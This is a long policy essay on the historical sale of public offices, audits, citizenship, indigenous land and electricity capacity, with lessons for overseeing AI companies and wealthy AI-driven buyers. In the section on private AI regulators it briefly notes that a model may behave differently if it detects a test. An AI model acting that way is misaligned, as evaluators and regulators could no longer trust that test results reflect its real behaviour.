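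Defenders such as Montesquieu also thought that selling offices chose better people than letting royal favourites hand them out. Tocqueville later argued, as Huang notes, that owning their posts made judges independent, but that the same security did serious harm in administration, where superiors need to hold officials responsible. The kings seem to have seen this too, because they didn't sell the post of intendant, one of the most powerful in the administration.

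In 1789, the French revolutionaries abolished venal offices, which were public posts that could be bought and sold. By then the posts were worth over 800 million livres, while the government's revenue in 1788 was at most 500 million, so compensating every holder would have taken more than a year and a half of revenue. Doyle (2009), in *The Price of Offices in Pre-Revolutionary France*, notes that sales returned for certain public functions early in the nineteenth century.

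### Governors who bought provinces in Spanish America

From 1670 to 1751 the Spanish Crown, short of money for its wars, sold more than 2,600 posts in its American empire. Many were provincial governorships, whose holders collected taxes and judged disputes. Guardado (2025) puts the average price of a governorship at about 4,000 pesos, or 44 years of daily wages for an indigenous labourer, in the *Introduction* to her book on these sales. Historians estimate that a governor could make 60,000 to 150,000 pesos from the post.

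Those figures show the problem with auctioning power. A candidate who planned to live on his salary could bid only what the salary would repay, while one who planned to extort money from the province could bid far more. Jeremy Bentham defended selling offices on condition that the holders lived on salaries, not fees. But Spanish governors had many other ways to make money, including the *repartimiento*, in which they forced people to buy goods at inflated prices.

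In *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru*, Guardado (2018) tested whether the chance to exploit the population affected who bought governorships. When Spain was at war in Europe, the Crown needed cash and cared less about the buyer's character. In those years, provinces where governors could profit more from the *repartimiento* sold for 16% more, relative to other provinces, and their buyers tended to have lower social status. Guardado assumes these buyers made worse officials because men without a noble name or a military career had less to lose by displeasing the king. Commoners may have been no greedier than nobles, but the provinces with the largest wartime price rises also had more uprisings while sales continued than in the three decades afterwards.

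The same provinces have lower household consumption and less schooling today. Much else has happened in Peru since 1751, so the sales may explain only part of this. But Guardado finds that the economic gap already existed in 1827.

The Crown had little reason to stop selling governorships, because it kept the money while the colonies paid to put down the rebellions. It also couldn't easily dismiss a bad governor, since it would have had to refund him. It ended the sales when its budget was healthier, but it had sold so many posts in advance that buyers were still governing parts of Peru in the 1770s.

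### Why Britain let officers buy their rank

A British infantry or cavalry officer usually bought his first commission, paid again for each promotion up to lieutenant-colonel, and sold his rank when he retired. By the nineteenth century, officers bought about three-quarters of commissions, according to Slater. Purchase saved the state from paying pensions, and the Duke of Wellington argued that it also brought in men of fortune and education who, unlike mercenaries, had a stake in the country. His argument would be much weaker for an AI-rich buyer whose income didn't depend on the country it was buying influence in.

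The Crown set official prices for officers' commissions, but buyers routinely and illegally paid more. Governments tried to stop this from 1766 onwards but never succeeded, which suggests that capping the price of an office doesn't work while the sale itself is legal. A royal commission reported in 1857 that purchase rewarded wealth over merit. It also found that an officer in battle was risking his family's savings as well as his life, because the state might not refund the price of his commission if he died. Yet buying out the officers could have cost more than £8 million, and the government did nothing.

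Britain ended the sale of army commissions in 1871, using a royal warrant to get past opposition in the House of Lords. The *Regulation of the Forces Act 1871* entitled officers to compensation when they retired, so Britain, like France, had to pay to recover public authority it had turned into private property.

Allen writes in *Purchase, Patronage, and Professions* that most European civil posts became salaried jobs in the first half of the nineteenth century, and he attributes the change to easier supervision. When a ruler can't check what an official does, he may prefer to sell the post and let the buyer keep the income from it. Salaries make sense once checking is easy. Governments now have a similar problem with AI companies, because few officials can test the companies' systems themselves. Governments are unlikely to sell inspectors' jobs, but they may let the companies hire the inspectors.

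### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly reports from outside auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. No firm could audit a factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But factories could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were evidently making the readings up.

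For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something else. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to the rule and randomly put about half under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
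- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Other factories reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

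The researchers also sent the colleges to some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found 59% over it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29% of readings.

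Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly through cleaner waste water. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Almost all of it came from the dirtiest factories, and a few extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of the measured difference. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's behavior. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of its actions against factories at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against factories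 just above it. Accurate reports changed what factories did only where a high reading was likely to have serious consequences.

Nobody can tell which part of the new system produced the results, because every factory in the group got random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat checks together. The researchers thought some parts would fail alone. For example, a higher fee without checks could go back to the factory as a kickback. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

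Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over time if the people making the repeat checks began to collude with auditors. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither the factory nor the regulator can choose the auditor.

### Private regulators for AI companies

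AI companies mostly choose their own outside testers and decide how much those testers may see, which is close to Gujarat's old system. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more formal arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper or better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the targets.

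The proposal is attractive because a private regulator can draw experts by paying salaries closer to those of the AI companies. It can also change its tests in a week, while an agency might need a year to change a rule. Public officials have a simpler job under the proposal, because they check the results and don't need to understand every method.

Companies may choose whichever regulator is easiest on them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this, which is reasonable where failures are frequent enough to measure. Suppose the standard allows each company a 0.1% chance of a disaster per year, and a lax regulator has ten clients that each actually have a 1% chance. There is a 61% chance (0.99^50) that none of them has a disaster in five years. The lax regulator would then look as good as a careful one, and would probably be cheaper. To detect lax regulators when disasters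 are rare, the government would have to repeat their tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems. An early version offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits. That would have given companies a strong reason to seek review, and an even stronger reason to seek a lenient reviewer, since the certificate would be valuable however they obtained it. An earlier version of another California law, Senate Bill 53, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The version that passed in 2025 instead requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

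Gujarat's system would need changes to work for AI. The colleges could repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment, but researchers still disagree about how to measure whether an AI system is dangerous, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Also, because there are only a handful of leading AI companies, a reviewer that annoyed one of them could lose much of its future business unless somebody else decided who got the work.

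### Buying a passport or a legal system

Rich buyers can also change which government has authority over them. Malta's 2020 scheme offered citizenship for €600,000 after three years' residence or €750,000 after one, plus spending on property and a €10,000 donation. In April 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the scheme broke EU law. The judges held that nationality rests on solidarity and good faith between a state and its citizens, so a member state can't grant nationality, and the EU citizenship that comes with it, simply in return for set payments. The Court's adviser had recommended ruling in Malta's favour six months earlier.

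A more practical objection is that the seller keeps the money while others live with the result. A Maltese passport lets its holder live anywhere in the EU, so when Malta sold one, it collected the fee and 26 other countries had to let the buyer live there. Similarly, when the Spanish Crown sold governorships, it kept the payment and the people of the province lived under the buyer.

However, buying citizenship is a prohibitively expensive way to gain control of a country. The winning party in Malta's 2022 election led by about 39,000 votes. Citizenship for that many people would have cost over €23 billion, the scheme allowed only 1,500 new citizens in total, and the secret ballot would have kept the buyer from checking how they voted. Citizenship is more useful to a buyer who wants somewhere to go when another country raises taxes or opens an investigation. The EU ruling doesn't affect the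 Caribbean states that sell passports.

A 2013 Honduran law let private promoters run zones with their own rules, courts and taxes. In one of these zones, Próspera, on the island of Roatán, the American company behind the project appoints four of the nine council members. The council needs a two-thirds majority, so the company can block any decision. Businesses there may follow the regulations of one of several dozen countries or propose their own.

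Supporters point out that people move to Próspera voluntarily, and that a poor country may gain from rules that investors trust. That is a fair point about those who sign up, but not about Hondurans outside the zone, including residents of the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock, who feared losing their land. Voters also couldn't easily reverse the decision. Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. The company, which says Honduras had promised it 50 years of legal stability, brought an international claim for nearly $10.8 billion, about a third of the country's annual output.

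### Jobs for former officials

A company can influence officials without paying them while they are in office. If it regularly hires former regulators at several times their old salaries, serving officials can see that a good relationship with it may lead to a well-paid job. Many governments therefore impose a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not lobby their old colleagues or, under stricter rules, work for companies they oversaw.

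Government jobs are valuable partly because of the contacts people make in them. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their expertise presumably hadn't changed, so the drop probably reflects the loss of their contact.

Cooling-off rules affect how officials behave, though not always as intended. Senior US federal employees face a one-year restriction after leaving if their basic pay exceeds a threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold. They estimate that in agencies with broad powers over well-paying industries, about a third of regulators gave up 5% of their potential pay to stay under it. Those regulators evidently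 cared about their future jobs, and the salary threshold gave them a way to avoid the restriction.

Stricter rules can also discourage good candidates. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (2024), Raymond Fisman and colleagues found that when US states restricted lobbying by former legislators, fewer new candidates ran, particularly moderates and independents, and sitting legislators stayed in office longer. An AI regulator would find recruiting especially hard under such rules, because many of the people who understand the technology work for AI companies and may want to return to them.

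Making officials wait a year before joining an AI-rich buyer would do little to stop it from hiring them. The buyer could offer an official who earns $200,000 a year a job worth $2 million a year, starting twelve months after she leaves, and she would soon make up the lost salary. A two-year ban on working for any company she had reviewed would be harder to get around, especially if it covered consultancy and gifts of shares. The state could pay her salary during the ban. With 50 specialists leaving each year, this would cost about $20 million a year, which is little compared with the money at stake in their decisions.

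### Who pays, assigns and dismisses the reviewer

AI companies can pay for their own oversight without controlling it, for example through a levy that goes into a central fund, which pays reviewers a fee fixed in advance. The fee has to cover a thorough review, or reviewers will cut corners, as reviewers in Gujarat did. Reviewers should also be barred from selling other services to companies they might review, because a $5 million consulting contract could outweigh a $500,000 review fee.

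Reviewers should be assigned at random, not chosen by the company or a single official. Random assignment works well with dozens of auditors, but if only four teams can test an advanced model, a company could win favor with all four. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where reviewers need time to learn about a client, which seems sensible for AI. A second team, also assigned at random, could then repeat some of the tests without warning.

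Dismissal is the hardest of these choices. French judges were independent because the king couldn't easily remove them, but people in Peru suffered under bad governors who were also hard to remove. A reviewer of AI systems could serve a fixed term that the company under review couldn't shorten. The regulator could end the term early only for inaccurate work or misconduct, and would have to publish its evidence and defend the decision in court. Without these limits, the company might persuade the regulator to dismiss the reviewer.

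## Land

A company that owns the land under a town can decide who may farm, build or live there without bribing any official. The history of land sales also offers the closest precedent for AI-rich buyers, because indigenous communities have repeatedly faced settlers, planters and companies with far more money than they had. Some of these communities could sell their land to anyone, some could sell it only among themselves, and some couldn't sell it at all.

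### How allotment put tribal land on the market

Before the United States divided up the reservations, some tribes had rules that kept outsiders from buying land but allowed trade among members. According to ICT's *How US allotment policy devastated native lands*, local groups could sell their land-use rights to other members, but the whole nation held the land. In the 1830s, Creek and Cherokee laws forbade village leaders to sell land without the national council's permission, and tribal authorities executed some prominent men who did.

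The Dawes Act of 1887 replaced this system with individual ownership, in four steps:

1. The government surveyed a reservation and allotted a parcel to each member, at first 160 acres for the head of a household and 80 for a single adult. Members couldn't opt out.
2. It held each parcel in trust for 25 years. The family could use the land but not sell it.
3. The family then received full title, which lawyers call fee simple, and could sell to anyone. From 1906, federal agents could end the trust early for owners they judged "competent".
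4. The government declared the unallotted land "surplus" and offered it to settlers and businesses.

*Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) describes the alliance behind allotment between reformers, who wanted Native Americans to become landowning farmers, and politicians and speculators, who wanted the land. The trust period was the reformers' safeguard. President Theodore Roosevelt called allotment "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass".

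Native landholdings fell by 90 million acres, from 138 million in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss slightly lower, at more than 86 million acres. The Indian Reorganization Act ended allotment in 1934.

### Where the land went

Sales by individual owners can explain only about 30% of the loss of Indian land. *Indian Land Tenure, Economic Status, and Population Trends* reproduces an official 1934 inventory that counts ceded land, "surplus" land and lost allotments separately. Historians usually put the first two at about 60 million acres together. Buyers got that land because the government was willing to dispose of it. No family had owned it individually or decided to sell it, so a ban on private sales wouldn't have saved it.

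About 27 million more acres came from land that families did own. The government had allotted nearly 41 million acres, according to UCLA Anderson Review, so about two-thirds of that land left Native ownership in under 50 years. The totals don't separate willing sales from forced ones, but the land changed hands in at least three ways.

Some families sold because they couldn't afford to farm. A family with 160 acres but no plough had good reason to sell for cash, and the encyclopedia entry *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)* notes that federal spending on farm equipment was often no more than $10 a person per year.

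Others lost their land to unpaid taxes. Full title made a parcel subject to state and local property tax. Most owners couldn't pay, so the authorities seized and auctioned their land. The lawyer Stephen Pevar told HowStuffWorks that white buyers were "literally waiting in line" for the forfeited land. Federal agents had ended some owners' trusts and given them full title without an application.

The third way was fraud. At White Earth in Minnesota, laws of 1906 and 1907 let adults whom officials classed as "mixed blood" sell their land immediately. Speculators obtained false statements of ancestry and got people to sign deeds they couldn't read. At nearby Leech Lake, the secretary of the interior himself transferred inherited parcels without the agreement of all the heirs.

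*Land Titles and Dispossession* (Akee 2019) used the 1900 and 1910 censuses to compare White Earth with Red Lake, a Minnesota reservation that the government never allotted. Home ownership fell sharply at White Earth relative to Red Lake, households grew larger, and many people left their own farms for wage work. The study covers only two reservations, and White Earth already had more wage labourers in 1900. But *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households* (Dippel and Frye 2019) also found that people who received full title were less likely to own a home or live on a farm, which suggests that many had sold their land.

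The trust period delayed sales, but it didn't make families richer or lower the price of buying them out later. A restriction that expires on a known date mainly lets buyers know when they can buy, and one that doesn't cover taxes and debts leaves the land exposed to a forced sale.

### Hawaii after 1848

Hawaii's native government opened the land to buyers. In 1848, King Kamehameha III began dividing land among the crown, the chiefs and the government, replacing a system in which people held rights to use land. Laws passed in 1850 let foreigners own land and let commoners claim the plots they farmed. Commoners ended up with less than 30,000 acres, under 1% of the kingdom, partly because many never completed a claim. Sugar planters bought or leased much of the rest.

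Wealth from land then brought political power. In 1887 an armed group of mostly white residents forced King Kalākaua to accept a constitution that limited voting for the upper house to men with $3,000 of property or $600 of yearly income. Many Hawaiians lost that vote. In 1893 businessmen and planters helped to overthrow his successor while American marines were ashore, so land sales were only part of why the monarchy fell.

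A ban on sales had protected the crown's estate since 1865, but it didn't stop a new government from taking the estate.

The concentration lasted into the 1960s, when 72 private landowners held 47% of Hawaii's land. The legislature responded with a liability rule that forced large owners to sell house plots to the tenants living on them, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1984. In 2012, Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison bought about 98% of the island of Lānaʻi, home to some 3,000 people, along with its hotels and water utility. He had to persuade only one seller because earlier owners had combined the land.

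### What it costs to freeze land

The 1934 Act also made the trust permanent for allotments whose owners hadn't yet received full title. Families on those parcels could use the land and leave it to their children, but could rarely sell it. This left parcels that owners could sell scattered among parcels they couldn't.

Dippel and colleagues used satellite images to compare 42,164 trust plots with 26,393 fee-simple plots, each of 160 acres. Better land had tended to receive fee-simple title, so they compared each plot only with others in the same two-mile square, where soil, elevation and ruggedness were nearly identical. In a later version of the study, they found that fee-simple plots were 13% more likely to have buildings or other development and had 35% more cultivated land.

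They identify three causes:

- **Credit.** Banks won't lend against land they can't seize. When more banks opened near a reservation, development increased more on fee-simple plots. The same obstacle helps explain why so many Native Americans live in mobile homes, which a lender can repossess.
- **Plot size.** In dry country a farm may need far more than 160 acres. Fee-simple plots were 4.8 percentage points more likely to belong to a larger cultivated area, against an average of 31% for all plots.
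- **Divided ownership.** When an owner dies without a will, all the heirs share the whole plot. They can't sell it and split the money, and none of them can take out a mortgage to buy out the others.

The division of ownership gets worse with each generation. If each owner leaves three heirs, one owner becomes 81 after four generations, and any one of them may block a lease. The average trust plot now has 13 owners. One 40-acre plot in South Dakota had 439 owners by 1987, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent.

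The gap in development didn't exist in 1974 but had opened by 2012. Dippel and colleagues suggest that trust land fell behind as reservation economies moved from farming towards businesses that need buildings and loans. Assets frozen just before AI changes what they are useful for could fall behind in the same way.

Full title would add an estimated $973 to $4,765 to the value of an acre, or $156,000 to $762,000 for 160 acres. The estimate applies the effect of full title on land use to land prices near reservations in three states. It doesn't subtract the cost of new buildings or irrigation, so owners' net gain would be smaller.

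More crops on a fee-simple plot also don't show that the original family is better off, because if the family sold in 1920, the extra harvest belongs to somebody else. *Transforming Property*, an article in the California Law Review, questions whether reviving freely saleable private title is the answer for reservations. The satellite study measures how much a ban on sales reduces production, but the history of allotment shows that families can lose their land when there is no ban.

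Land that tribes own collectively complicates the case against bans on sale. Individuals can't sell this land either, yet tribes used it slightly more overall than families used trust plots, though the difference was only borderline significant. Development on tribal land also grew about as fast as on fee-simple land from 1974 to 2012. The worst arrangement seems to be one that prevents sale but keeps splitting ownership among individuals.

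Repairing the damage is expensive. A legal settlement gave the Interior Department $1.9 billion to buy divided interests from willing owners and return them to tribes.

### Shares that Alaska Natives cannot sell

In 1971 Congress settled Native land claims in Alaska by transferring about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to new corporations. Eligible Alaska Natives alive at the time typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and many also received shares in a village corporation.

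At first, Congress repeated the mistake of the Dawes Act by banning the sale of shares in Alaska Native corporations for only 20 years. Many shareholders feared that when the ban expired in 1991, outsiders would gain control of the land by buying shares from poor families who needed cash. In 1987, Congress amended the law to keep the ban in place unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. None of the twelve regional corporations in Alaska has done so.

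Unlike the households in the water town, these shareholders must first vote on whether anybody may sell. Approval requires a majority of all voting power, not just of the votes cast. If 10,000 people have equal votes and 6,000 take part, 5,001 must agree, which is 83% of those voting. A buyer could still promise everyone a high price if the vote passes, but the shareholders would at least know what they were choosing.

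The corporate form also prevents some of the trouble with inherited plots. If four children inherit 100 shares, each may receive 25, but the corporation can lease a mine without all four agreeing. A descendant can receive shares as a gift from a close relative, and some corporations have issued new shares to people born after 1971. Non-Natives may inherit shares but generally can't vote them.

Because shareholders can't sell their shares, they give up the sale price and the ability to borrow against them. They also depend on managers whom no outside bidder can remove through a takeover. The Bering Straits corporation, for example, went bankrupt in 1986 after bad investments. The ban applies only to shares, so a board can still sell land. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, several village corporations sold land or development rights to public agencies for conservation.

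### Fiji and the Northern Mariana Islands

Fiji's rule is stricter. After Britain took control in 1874, the colonial governor stopped private purchases of native land. Officials briefly allowed sales again in the early 1900s, and buyers acquired roughly 100,000 acres before the ban returned. Indigenous Fijian groups still own nearly 90% of the country's land and can't sell it to private buyers. Since 1940 a central board has leased it out for them.

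The owners have kept their land but had limited control over the income. For decades the board took up to a quarter of the rent, and chiefs took a fixed share of the rest until 2011, when the government required equal shares for members. The law has also capped farm rents at 6% of the land's unimproved value.

Tenant farmers in Fiji suffer too. Many descend from workers Britain brought from India to grow sugar. When their 30-year leases began to expire in 1997, thousands had to leave farms their families had worked for generations. The country's cane harvest fell from over 4 million tonnes in the mid-1990s to under 2 million in 2010, though coups and lower European sugar prices also contributed.

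The Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory in the Pacific, allow more trade. Article XII of their constitution lets only people of Northern Marianas descent buy land or hold a lease longer than 55 years. Owners can sell to one another, and a bank that forecloses on a mortgage may hold the land for a limited time before passing it to an eligible buyer. Because of that exception, owners can get some of the loans that holders of trust land cannot.

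Outsiders soon looked for workarounds. During a tourism boom in the 1980s, some paid an eligible islander to buy land and lease it back to them. Because the constitution makes a forbidden purchase void, sellers could later sue to recover land that had risen in value, which made lenders and developers nervous about every title. Outsiders could also buy through companies, because the constitution originally counted a company as local if eligible people held 51% of its voting shares. Voters raised that requirement to 100% in 1985.

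In 1990 a federal appeals court upheld Article XII of the Northern Mariana Islands constitution, which restricts land ownership to people of Northern Marianas descent. But this rule treats lifelong residents of other descent as outsiders. A rule aimed at AI-rich buyers could use residence or total holdings instead. Voters can also change Article XII, and the same court ruled in 2016 that all citizens of the islands may vote on changes to it, whatever their descent, so a buyer could campaign for its repeal.

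### When a lease is nearly a sale

A community that won't sell its land can still earn money by leasing it, and builders will invest if the lease is long enough. In Palm Springs, California, the Agua Caliente tribe and a railway company received alternate square miles of desert. Building on the tribe's squares lagged behind building on the railway's until 1959, when Congress permitted 99-year leases. A study by Akee found that the gap later largely closed.

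But a long lease transfers most of what a buyer wants. Suppose land earns the same amount every year, and a buyer could earn a return *r* on its money elsewhere. The share of the land's total value that a lease of *T* years gives the buyer is:

*share of value = 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T*

| Length of lease | If the buyer could earn 5% elsewhere | If the buyer could earn 10% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 39% | 61% |
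| 25 years | 70% | 91% |
| 55 years | 93% | Over 99% |
| 99 years | 99% | Almost 100% |

A 55-year lease in the Northern Marianas is therefore worth nearly as much as a purchase. A data-centre developer whose buildings will be obsolete in 25 years also loses little by leasing instead of buying. If the owners take all the rent upfront and spend it, they will have neither the land nor any rent from it for two generations.

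Rent reviews matter as much as the length of the lease. In 1892, residents of Salamanca, a New York city on Seneca land, took 99-year leases at fixed rents, often between $1 and $10 a year. Because the rents were fixed, tenants captured nearly all the increase in the land's value. But the Seneca Nation had leased the land instead of selling it, so it could require market rents when the leases ended in 1991, after a settlement that also brought it $60 million.

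On allotted reservations, leasing sometimes put outsiders in control immediately. According to the encyclopedia entry on the Dawes Act, the government often forced owners to lease land it considered unproductive, usually for little money. Longer leases didn't reliably replace sales. A study described in Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship on Long-Term Leasing Act of 1955* found that land on reservations under state jurisdiction kept moving into fee simple after Congress allowed longer terms.

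### Bans on foreign home buyers

New Zealand and Canada have recently tried barring foreign buyers rather than banning sales. New Zealand stopped most foreigners from buying existing homes in October 2018, with exceptions for Australians and Singaporeans. Foreigners had been making about 3% of purchases nationally and around a fifth in central Auckland. Their national share soon fell below 1%.

House prices still rose by more than half over the next three years, mostly because interest rates were so low. The ban may still have kept prices lower than they would otherwise have been, by an amount that would be hard to see in such a boom. If foreigners make 3% of purchases, and a 1% fall in prices leads local people to buy 1% more homes, removing the foreigners lowers prices by about 3%.

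Since March 2026, New Zealand has let holders of its investor visa buy a home worth at least NZ$5 million. New Zealand Sotheby's International Realty's *Election 2026* (2026) counted 174 home sales above that price by October, 32 of them to visa holders. The agency wants a lower threshold in some regions, which would give it more customers. Preston's *Chinese buyer with golden visa snaps up award-winning Christchurch home for $5.5m* (2026) reports that a buyer from China made Christchurch's first purchase under the scheme in November, for $5.5 million.

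The exemption admits the buyers with the most money. It may still be reasonable, because the price threshold keeps them from buying homes that ordinary families could afford, and owning one mansion gives the owner little power over the neighbours. A similar exemption would be less reasonable for farmland or the only site for a port.

Canada banned most foreign purchases of homes in January 2023, then loosened the rules within three months. The maximum fine is only C$10,000, but a court can also order a sale and keep the buyer from profiting from it. In *Ottawa relaxes rules on foreign buyers, but affordability challenges still remain* (Serapio, 2026), one Canadian estate agent says her foreign business dried up. But in *Canada’s foreign homebuyer ban did little to cool housing* (Niari, 2026), the economist Mike Moffatt sees little evidence that the ban made housing more affordable.

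In November 2026 the Canadian government announced it would extend the ban on foreigners buying existing homes to January 2029 but exempt new homes. The idea, which comes from Australia, is that foreign buyers can pay for extra homes without outbidding Canadians for existing ones. Yinnon Geva, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Serapio that propping up demand is an odd way to bring prices down. Punwasi (2026), in *Canada To Lift Ban On Foreign Buyers of New Homes For “Affordability”*, adds that foreign ownership was concentrated in new buildings before the ban. Non-residents owned 13.4% of recently built condominiums in British Columbia in 2020.

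The exemption makes sense if foreign buyers lead builders to add homes, but not if they only buy the thousands of unsold condominiums in Toronto and Vancouver. These bans also exclude buyers based on nationality rather than wealth. A similar American rule would have stopped a foreign nurse from buying a flat in Honolulu, but it would not have applied to Larry Ellison, an American billionaire.

### Which limits kept control

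The rules in Alaska, Fiji and the Northern Marianas have kept most of the protected land or shares out of outsiders' ownership for decades. These rules either had no expiry date or had it removed before it took effect, so buyers could not simply wait for them to end. The Dawes Act's temporary ban failed, and Hawaii had no general ban. Governments also differed in how strongly they wanted native owners to keep the land, so the wording of each rule explains only part of the result.

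Alaska's arrangement looks like the best model for land that a community can manage together. It blocks individual sales but lets the members decide later to allow them, and a board can use the land without asking every heir. However, shareholders can't cash out and may be stuck with poor managers. Where families farm separate plots, a market restricted to members may be better, because a farmer can sell to a neighbour and leave. Dippel and colleagues point to Mexico, where farmers on communal land received individual titles between 1993 and 2006, and each community decided whether members could sell to outsiders.

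Prices are lower when fewer people can buy. If the water town adopted Alaska's rule but allowed sales between residents, the indebted household might get $10,000 for its share from a neighbour instead of $20,000 from the firm. The other households could make up some of the difference through a common fund that buys shares from people who need cash. Paying an extra $5,000 to each of 20 such households would cost the town $100,000, or $100 per household.

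## Electricity, water and other critical infrastructure

The firm in the water town could buy its cooling water without owning the water company. It would then compete with households for a limited supply and might push up their bills, though rules about prices or priority can restrain a large customer. If it owned the company, it would set the bills itself and choose whose taps to turn off in a drought. Restraining it would then require limits on who may gain control of the company or on what the owner may do with it.

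So far the AI industry has mainly bought the output of infrastructure, above all electricity for data centres. Even these purchases affect people who had no part in them.

### How one customer can raise everyone's electricity price

A power grid needs enough plants to get through the hottest afternoon and the coldest night. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington DC, secures this capacity through auctions, normally three years ahead. It pays owners to promise that their plants will be available, and customers pay separately for the electricity the plants generate. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets its demand. Every plant it accepts gets the same price, which in a simple case is the offer from the last plant accepted.

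Suppose five power plants can each supply 100 megawatts (MW), and their owners ask for $20, $40, $60, $100 and $300 per MW per day. Existing customers need 300 MW, so the grid operator buys from the three cheapest plants and pays all of them the third plant's price of $60. The customers pay $18,000 a day. If a data centre then adds 100 MW of demand, the operator also needs the fourth plant, and the price rises to $100 for everyone. The data centre pays $10,000 a day, but the existing customers now pay $30,000 for the same 300 MW. Their extra $12,000 goes to the owners of the first three plants, who were already willing to run them for $60 or less.

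Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) set out a respectable defence of the single price in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, written for New Jersey's utility regulator. A single price gives plant owners a reason to ask only for what they need, and a high price should attract new plants. If the grid operator paid each owner what they asked for, owners would try to guess the highest acceptable offer and ask for that.

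New power plants are slow to come online. A data centre can open within two or three years, while a recent study found that new gas projects in PJM took an average of 7.4 years just to get from an application to a connection agreement. The cost of building a gas plant has also risen from about $1,100 per kilowatt in 2022 to as much as $3,000, partly because manufacturers can't make turbines fast enough. Until more plants open, high prices mostly benefit the owners of existing ones.

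### What data centres have cost PJM's customers

PJM's capacity price was $28.92 per MW per day for the year beginning in June 2024 and $269.92 for the year after. In July 2026, the auction for 2028–29 reached a temporary price cap of $325, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). That is about $119,000 per MW a year, up from $10,600 in 2024–25. PJM estimated that without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 and the auction's $16.4 billion total would have been about $13.3 billion higher, according to POWER Magazine. Even at the capped price, PJM ended up 6,831 MW short of its reliability target, and new or upgraded plants supplied only 525 MW.

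Joseph Bowring, whose company independently monitors PJM's markets, attributes $6.3 billion of the July total to data centres. He puts their share over four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46%, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). His company calculates such figures by comparing each auction with a version that excludes the new demand. Lahvis and colleagues report that large new users raised the 2026–27 auction's revenue by 82.1% but the capacity it bought by only 0.7%.

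Much of this demand was only a forecast. Utility Dive reports that the monitor traced $6.5 billion in costs from the December 2025 auction to data centres, about $6.2 billion of it to data centres not yet built.

These totals overstate what households pay, because utilities with their own plants or long-term contracts don't pay the auction price for that supply. Capacity is also only part of a bill. PJM's total wholesale costs had risen 46% to $56.7 billion by August 2026, and data centres accounted for 9% of them (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). In New Jersey, average bills rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of the capacity price.

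PJM's own methods may be at fault too. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, estimate that errors in PJM's model will cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells energy data and its own version of the model, so it has an interest in the argument. The two explanations can both be true, since data centres can cause a shortage and a badly designed auction can make it more expensive than it had to be.

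### Making large users pay their own way

Some states now charge data centres under separate tariffs. In 2025, Ohio's regulator required new data centres above 25 MW in the territory of AEP Ohio, a large utility, to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A developer that reserves 100 MW and uses 40 MW must still pay for 85 MW. Requests to connect then fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW, which suggests that many had been speculative. The tariff keeps other customers from paying for power lines that a developer abandons. It doesn't stop the price of generating capacity from rising, because data centres still compete with other customers for the same power plants.

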